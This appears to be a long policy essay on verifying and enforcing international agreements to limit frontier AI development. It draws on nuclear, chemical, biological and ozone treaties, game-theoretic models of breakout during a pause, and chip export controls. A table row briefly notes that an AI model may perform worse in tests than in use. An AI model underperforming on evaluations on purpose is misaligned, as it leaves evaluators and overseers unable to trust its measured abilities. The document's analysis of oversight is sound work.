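The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most countries accept its inspections, known as safeguards, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in an audit, governments report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors check these reports by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and reviewing footage from cameras they have installed.

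The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a cheat could turn each material into a weapon. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and aims to notice the loss of that much within one month if the plutonium is ready to use, or within three months if it is still in spent fuel. The deadline for ordinary reactor uranium is a year, because it would need much more work.

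An audit can find gaps in the accounts but miss a project that was never in them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. A government has to accept the protocol separately, and some have not.

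North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation does not always stop it. North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. In 1992 the agency's laboratories found that the samples did not match this account and that North Korea had probably extracted plutonium several times. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had caught it. Other governments never found a response that was both strong enough and safe enough to use, so L in the formula was too low even though p was high.

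### Two bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped create the convention and at about the same time greatly expanded its secret biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes disguised as civilian drug research centers.

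In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials doubted this explanation but could not disprove it, and they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

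Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would probably miss cheating while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, between detecting violations and protecting secrets, is especially severe for biological weapons because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in a small room with equipment that also makes vaccines.

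The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate in The Hague. Governments declared more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious place in another country, and the host may cover equipment or shut down computers that have nothing to do with the complaint. In the convention's first 25 years, no government demanded one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

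Even this system has missed a lot. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons, but the organization's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force later used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent from a family developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Inspectors were very good at counting declared stockpiles but much worse at finding a few undeclared kilograms.

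Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two conventions. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and most armies had little use for chemical weapons. Biological weapons inspectors might well have failed to find the Soviet program in the 1970s, but they would have forced the Soviet government to keep up a detailed lie in front of experts at every site it declared.

### What inspectors could check in AI

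Inspectors can look for frontier training runs by counting chips, because each run needs so many. Suppose a run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip completes about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 129,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 260 megawatts, as much as about 200,000 American homes. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years for the same run.

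*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, as well as chips that report their own location or raise an alert when someone uses them for an unauthorized purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these methods in a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, ban some research, track chips and check how owners use them. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

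| What an agreement might cover | How inspectors could check it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Visits to the few factories that make advanced ones, and sales records | A country might build a factory in secret, though this would be slow and expensive |
| Existing chips | Serial numbers, customer records and location reports | Some chips changed hands before anyone kept track |
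| Large data centers | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | The building looks the same whatever the chips are doing |
| Declared training runs | Records that inspectors can test by repeating parts of the work | Checking may expose trade or military secrets |
| Small training runs | Little beyond tips and audits | They need few chips and could be almost anywhere |
| Better algorithms | Interviews and reviews of research | An idea fits in one person's head |
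| A model's abilities | Tests by outside evaluators | A model may perform worse in a test than in use |

Most proposals rely more on tracking AI chips than on searching for secret data centers. Developers are increasingly able to spread one training run over several sites, so one that breaks the agreement may not need a single conspicuous building. A chip that reports its location proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, so the reports are only as trustworthy as the protection of that key.

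Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to check what the chips are being used for. In one approach, developers save regular snapshots of a model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot. Inspectors later pick some stretches of training at random and have a secure computer repeat them. If 1% of the stretches were misreported, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% were misreported, the chance drops to 26%. Even when everyone is honest, the repeated work doesn't always match exactly, because large numbers of chips working together produce slightly different results each time. Researchers still have to settle how large a mismatch inspectors should accept.

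Like the covers on the warheads, this method protects secrets during an inspection. Inspectors can check one fact without getting a copy of the model, which a rival would have reason to steal. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks such research could make future agreements easier by reducing the cost of verification and the security worries. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because governments would have to open some of their most sensitive equipment to inspectors.

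Better algorithms are a more basic problem, because they let the same number of chips do more. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the run that takes 129,000 chips today would take about 4,800 in three years. A limit on computing would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. SALT I had a similar weakness, because it limited what governments could count and they shifted their competition to things they couldn't count.

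Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often identical and are used throughout the economy. Telling them apart, they argue, would mean prying into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks.

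Coe and Vaynman's objection is strong against a treaty on military uses of AI but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which inspectors could apply without knowing whether a run was military. Loss of control could also begin with a civilian model, so being able to recognize military hardware would not prevent it. Chips in commercial data centers are closer to Coe and Vaynman's example of the plutonium plant, and research on algorithms is closer to the bomb workshop.

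### An agreement with a clock

Even good inspections may become inadequate as a pause goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and asks how long they could keep an agreement to stop improving their most capable AI. Both would continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one country secretly advances while the other holds back.

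The follower has more than six months of catching up to do, because it has been learning from the leader. In the model about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader's work. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and must cover the last stretch with its own slower research. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

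where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13% and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months.

The leader therefore has about 12 months to discover a breakout and restart its own program. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips, for instance to serve customers with existing AI systems. The model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waits a year before cheating has more chips with which to close the same gap.

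Gan then gives each country four payoffs: 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over mutual restraint. If the other side catches it in time, its payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. By the formula at the start, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

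If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will accept a loss larger than that gain, so m can be at most 0.056, which is enough to reach 32% only if w is at least 6.9 months.

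| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating, after paying for it | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 1 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

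Two changes make the agreement last longer. If the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10% to 6.8% in the example. Cooperation is then more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

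In this model, the minimum level of monitoring deters cheating only by making it no better than cooperating. A country that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Governments facing a possible catastrophe might find that risk hard to accept, even if their rivals had no incentive to cheat. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a breakout at the start of the pause would need an m of 0.19, which would cost about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

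The dates also rest on a long list of assumptions:

- The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements of China or the United States.
- The leader can restart at once. If restarting takes two months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.
- Computing power doubles every six months whatever the countries agree. If it doubles every three, the date is again month 10.9.
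- A breakout by the leader takes 12 months to become decisive, however late in the pause it begins. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.
- The follower has far less computing power. With as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible unless monitoring became cheaper.
- The follower wins its prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the model's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the final milestone first.
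- Inspectors never raise false alarms, and the countries cannot renegotiate.

In the model, the cost of monitoring includes only money and effort. It leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle, so the model is too optimistic in that respect.

The results depend most on the invented risks. The underlying scenario gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, far higher than in the payoffs above. When Gan uses that figure, the leader at first has no good response to a breakout, because joining a race would be worse than letting the follower go ahead. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a lower risk of 28%, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. The month in which an agreement fails is therefore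 little more than an illustration, but the reason it fails is a more robust result. The time to respond can shrink unnoticed while the gap between two countries stays stable.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which proposes Plan A, a plan that depends on rivals being able to check that an agreement is kept. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would agree to develop AI at a controlled pace, pause in 2035 when it reached the level of top human experts, and resume in about 2040, after using the expert-level systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

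Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes three steps. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous data centers that hold most of them. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors could install and check monitoring equipment. Developers could have this equipment ready in a year or two. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

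A five-year pause extends well beyond any of the dates in Gan's example. At the assumed rate, computing power would grow about a thousandfold in that time. But the comparison is inexact because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models, whereas Plan A's begins at a later and more dangerous stage. More importantly, the cheater in Gan's example can use its whole growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, foreign auditors would be watching most of those chips, and a secret project could use only the missing 1.5%.

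In Gan's model, growing computing power drives progress, so a secret project would nearly stop advancing if its hidden stock of chips could not grow. Joint control of the chip factories may therefore matter more than finding the last hidden chips. Still, the missing 1.5% of chips would provide about 12% of the research speed under Gan's assumption that speed rises with the square root of computing power. Better algorithms could also make the hidden chips more useful every year. The planners think a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive, which is one reason they give for not prolonging the pause.

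They also put the chance that a covert project would succeed at less than 10% and conclude that it would not be worth trying. A reader disputed this in a comment to the AI Futures Project, arguing that China might sign, slow the United States down and run a secret project anyway. A low chance of success deters cheating only if failed attempts are also likely to be discovered. With the payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race, and a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only when success is worth more than 22 if every failed project is discovered and leads to a race. If failed projects stay hidden and come to nothing, the cheater loses almost nothing by trying, and cheating is worthwhile whenever success is worth more than 4.

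A country could instead leave the agreement openly and take back its audited chips. To make this pointless, Plan A proposes letting each side disable the other's newest data centers, or building those centers in third countries where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Few governments have given a rival that kind of power over their economy. The power would also have to be protected from hackers and from a rival that invented an excuse to use it.

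Officials would also have to interpret any alarm. A mismatch in the chip count could be a clerical error or the beginning of a breakout, and they would have to decide which while under pressure from allies, companies and voters. New START's inspectors had years of practice at such judgments, but the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with warhead counts, still kept them from resuming their work after the pandemic. Plan A's pause would have to survive other disputes between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, including over Taiwan, and at least one American presidential election.

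## How agreements bring in countries that would rather stay out

Inspectors can check only the countries that have agreed to let them in. A country that stays out can free-ride on the members' restraint. Countries that are behind may also refuse because a freeze would keep the leader in front, and they may suspect that this is all the leader wants.

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to attract members, get them to comply and ask enough of them to make a difference, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries, struggled to do all three. The United States never ratified it, partly because it feared leakage, in which polluting industries grow in countries without limits. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. China and India joined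 because the protocol did not require them to cut anything. Almost every country belongs to the UN climate convention of 1992 and complies with it because it does not require cuts either.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

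American CFC producers first disputed the science. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them unless the law required it. By 1986 the producers expected new American rules, which would have left their European competitors free to keep selling CFCs. That September, their lobby group and DuPont publicly supported international limits. A common rule would bind their competitors too and create a market for the substitutes.

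The US government also had good reason to act whatever others did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the planned cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075. It estimated the benefits, mostly lives saved from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. The United States was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, which makes them an easier case than AI.

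Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It had four main terms:

- *Cuts.* Members would freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998.
- *Delay for poorer countries.* Developing countries that used little could wait ten years before making these cuts.
- *A minimum membership.* The protocol bound nobody until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.
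- *Trade limits.* Members would stop buying CFCs from nonmembers, then stop selling to them, and later stop buying their products that contained CFCs. An outsider that could prove it was keeping to the limits would be exempt.

The market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

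Trade limits did not persuade China and India, which had huge home markets and expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. They pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and that Western companies would now profit from the substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production completely and set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching in poorer countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, which has since spent several billion dollars.

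By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 level in a few decades, according to the Institute of Directors article *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, by Barrett and others.

Members were supposed to stop making CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that the amount in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before, and that somebody was probably making more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. In 2019 researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the extra emissions to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese government raided factories and prosecuted producers, and by the end of that year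 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

Detecting the violation took about six years, even though anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. A secret AI project leaves no trace in the air, and six years would be far too long to wait. But China kept to the agreement once others had exposed the violation. By then its companies could buy substitutes, and it had little to gain from defending a few illegal factories.

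### When joining starts to pay

Barrett explains how trade limits can make treaty membership spread by itself. Suppose 100 countries share a problem. A country that joins a treaty gives up 3 units of benefit, and its restraint brings 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all 100 join, each gains 100 and gives up 3. But each country's own decision to join brings it only 1 unit for the 3 it gives up, so it stays out however many others have joined.

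Now suppose that members refuse to trade in certain goods with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.1 for every member. Joining when there are already k members is worth

1 − 3 + 0.1k,

which is positive when k is more than 20. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' restraint, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

| Existing members | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
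|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | −1 |
| 20 | −2 | −2 |
| 30 | −2 | −3 |
| 60 | −2 | −6 |

The trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. No country wants to join first, but once more than 20 have joined, the rest want to join too. A minimum membership requirement like the Montreal Protocol's helps a treaty reach that point, because countries can ratify early without the risk of being the only ones held to the limits.

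Trade limits also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose a member loses 0.1 for each outsider it stops trading with. A country that joins gains access to the k existing members but loses access to the other 99 − k countries, so joining benefits it only when there are at least 60 members. The limits therefore work best on goods that members can easily buy from one another.

Outsiders must also believe that members will impose the penalty. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on foreign steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. Its rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU threatened tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU imposed its own.

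Nobody can say how many countries joined the Montreal Protocol because of its trade limits, since CFC producers also had substitutes to sell and poorer countries had a fund to draw on. The example shows how such limits could work, but its numbers are invented.

### Who gives up what first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered, on certain conditions, to give them up. A government committee proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country, including the Soviet Union, should be able to use its Security Council veto to block the punishment of a violator.

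Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs, about nine at the time, only after the system of control was working. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, though the United States would still have known how to make them. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

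A better order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already started a crash program to build a bomb, with help from spies inside the American project, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Rivals can reduce the danger of going first by splitting an exchange into steps. If each side gives up a tenth of what it has promised and then waits for the other to do the same, neither can lose more than a tenth by being cheated. This works for missiles or chips, which officials can count and divide, but a government that knows how to train a powerful model cannot give up a tenth of that knowledge.

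### The nuclear bargain that lasted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognized the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and let them keep their weapons for the time being. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they gained a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate toward disarmament "in good faith".

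The original American and Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had it, and several of them could have built one within a decade. They insisted on articles about civil nuclear technology and disarmament, which were added before the UN General Assembly approved the text in 1968.

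In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and held its first nuclear test three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programs as members. But South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

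The treaty explains only part of this record. Many countries could do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs. Civil nuclear help could also contribute to the spread of weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and several studies have found that countries that receive nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons.

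After India's 1974 nuclear test, most nuclear exporters began to demand that customers join nonproliferation agreements, so countries that stayed out had more trouble buying nuclear technology. But in 2008 the main exporters exempted India, which had still not joined. India then received much of what members had been promised in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

The five recognized nuclear powers have only partly kept their promise to disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up its warheads, but Russia invaded 20 years later. Both cases, especially Ukraine's, give governments reason to be cautious about giving up a powerful kind of AI in exchange for promises.

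### Paying for restraint with technology

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, presents a model of AI races inspired by the nuclear bargain. The title refers to the agency that inspects nuclear programs and also helps countries use nuclear energy. In each round of the model, a leading country and a follower each decide whether to do AI research. Discoveries are useful in themselves, and one will eventually produce transformative AI, which gives the first country to reach it a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that hurt both countries.

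The two countries can make a deal in which the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives one of its older ones to the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race. Under the deal, the leader can be certain it will arrive first, and the follower gets a steady supply of tested technology without doing its own research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

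In one worked case, a country that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each advance beyond the leader's current level has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 a round from then on, and losing costs 4 a round. What happens depends on the size of the gap:

| Follower's distance behind | Follower's chance of winning if both race | Result |
|---|---|---|
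| 1 discovery | 35% | The follower prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Both prefer the deal |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader refuses to share |

The case's settings determine the chances of winning. A follower close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, while one far behind does not worry the leader enough to make sharing worthwhile. If the loser lost only 1 a round instead of 4, the leader would not share, whatever the gap between them. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, because the leader has more to lose from a race.

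The middle distance between leader and follower matters mainly when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a distant follower in the race. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out without any payment. If they are extremely valuable, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

Sharing technology can persuade a follower to stop racing when money cannot. A follower that received one large payment could take it and keep racing. If the leader paid in installments, it would pull further ahead while the follower stood still, and it could stop paying once the follower was too far behind to be a threat. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses at the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

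Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can sometimes survive without inspectors. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely and harmful, a follower may gain more from free technology than from a secret project. But the follower in this model accepts that the leader will win, and the model ends when it does. A real government would ask what the leader would do after winning, and the leader would struggle to make a promise that anyone could enforce afterward.

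The leading Chinese AI models are only some months behind the American ones, so China may be a follower too close to give up. This is only a suspicion, because nobody knows how to convert months into the discoveries used to measure a lead in the theoretical model. Most other countries are unlikely to win, so the leaders have no reason to pay them to leave the race, though the leaders may want their help in preventing misuse and accidents.

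### What an AI agreement could offer

Reactors and bombs need some of the same knowledge but different factories, so exporters could supply one while inspectors watched for the other. AI is harder to divide. A model that designs medicines may also help design weapons, and one that writes ordinary software may speed up the building of its successor. An agreement could still offer several things:

| Offer | Why a follower might want it | Difficulty |
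|---|---|---|
| Use of the leader's models over the internet | It gets the benefits without building a frontier model | The leader can cut it off at any time |
| Model weights | It keeps them if relations turn bad | The leader cannot take them back if it cheats |
| Chips | They support its own AI industry | They could also run a secret project |
| Safety methods | They prevent accidents at home | Developers may publish them anyway |
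| Money, or medicines discovered with AI | They involve little dangerous technology | The leader may stop supplying them |

Giving a country access to an American AI model over the internet resembles the installments that fail in Stafford and Trager's model. A country that closed its own laboratories and relied on that access would soon be unable to restart them, and the United States could then raise the price or end the service. Handing over the model's weights creates the opposite problem, because the country has nothing to lose by cheating once it has them.

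Chips come closest to a balance, because a country that received a regular supply would lose it by cheating but would keep the chips it already had if the leader cheated. As in Plan A, the parties could keep the chips in data centers that foreign auditors monitor. The leader would have to sell chips to its rival, which the United States is now trying to avoid.

### Chips as a penalty

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this by renting chips in other countries. A rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China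 or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, less than 1% of the 129,000 chips in the earlier example of a large training run. Data centers that work together count as one, so a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over many sites. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

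The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Senators have proposed laws that would force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

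These controls probably hurt China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to foreign data centers. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and the penalty for being excluded shrinks with each year it succeeds.

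### Copying and open models

A developer that can copy a rival's model by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers, has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access. The dispute over distillation is therefore relevant to any negotiation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

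Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended using American models to train Chinese ones as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official said Washington considers the technique the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Both views fit the public evidence, because outsiders cannot see the companies' training data or know how well their models would have done without the technique.

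The dispute could become part of a bargain. American developers could license Chinese companies to use certain models to train their own, on condition that the resulting models keep tested safeguards. The United States would first have to make unlicensed copying difficult, because at present a company that waits for permission may fall behind one that does not.

Open-weight models weaken exclusion in a similar way. A country that loses access to American models can download a slightly weaker open-weight one for free. In the tipping example, if free alternatives cut an outsider's loss from 0.1 to 0.05 per member, a country would gain from joining only after 40 countries had joined, instead of 20.

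Solving this by banning the release of powerful open models would require a large sacrifice from their developers, and from users who chose these models because no foreign company can switch them off. Unless they got something as dependable in return, they could fairly see the agreement as a way to protect the sales of the leading American companies. A narrower rule could leave existing models alone and apply only to new ones that fail a test for dangerous abilities, but it would still require a test that everyone trusts.

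### The position of middle powers

Some countries other than the two leaders control things that both need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce many of those chips. Other countries have minerals, cheap electricity or large markets. The United States has been trying to organize these countries since December 2025 through Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supplies AI depends on.

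In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) repeats an early Financial Times report that counted eight partners. The declaration sets up working groups, but it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China (iFeng, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026).

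Singapore signed the declaration in the same week that the American chip rule put it among the five countries whose buyers need licenses, so joining did not bring the main benefit a partner might expect. Bean supports the partnership in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but warns that it will suffer if members do not see clear benefits, and he finds few results so far. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Some European governments worry that American rules would limit their freedom to make their own.

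Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States would win the AI race and wanted American-led systems to be the global default. He told Congress that the question was who would control the industry behind AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", according to New India Abroad. Governments that expect to be dependent may see this as a reason to keep a second supplier.

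China presents itself as that supplier. Its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". China has an interest in saying so, but the description is accurate in China's case, because it has no way to qualify for membership.

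Besides chips, middle powers could demand early warning of accidents, guaranteed access to models and a seat on whatever body writes the safety tests as conditions of their cooperation. The Montreal Protocol's fund gave poorer countries half the votes because the agreement could not work without them. No single middle power has that much influence over AI, and each may prefer a private deal with Washington or Beijing to a slow negotiation alongside its neighbors. The companies and countries that make chips and chipmaking machines have the best chance of getting the terms they want.

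### Can controls meant for winning support an agreement?

The American controls have created some of what an agreement would need. Officials are learning who owns advanced chips, where they are and who rents them. The United States could also offer access to chips, and it has already changed its terms. In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, the government began to consider sales of some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The conditions included outside testing and safeguards against remote use.

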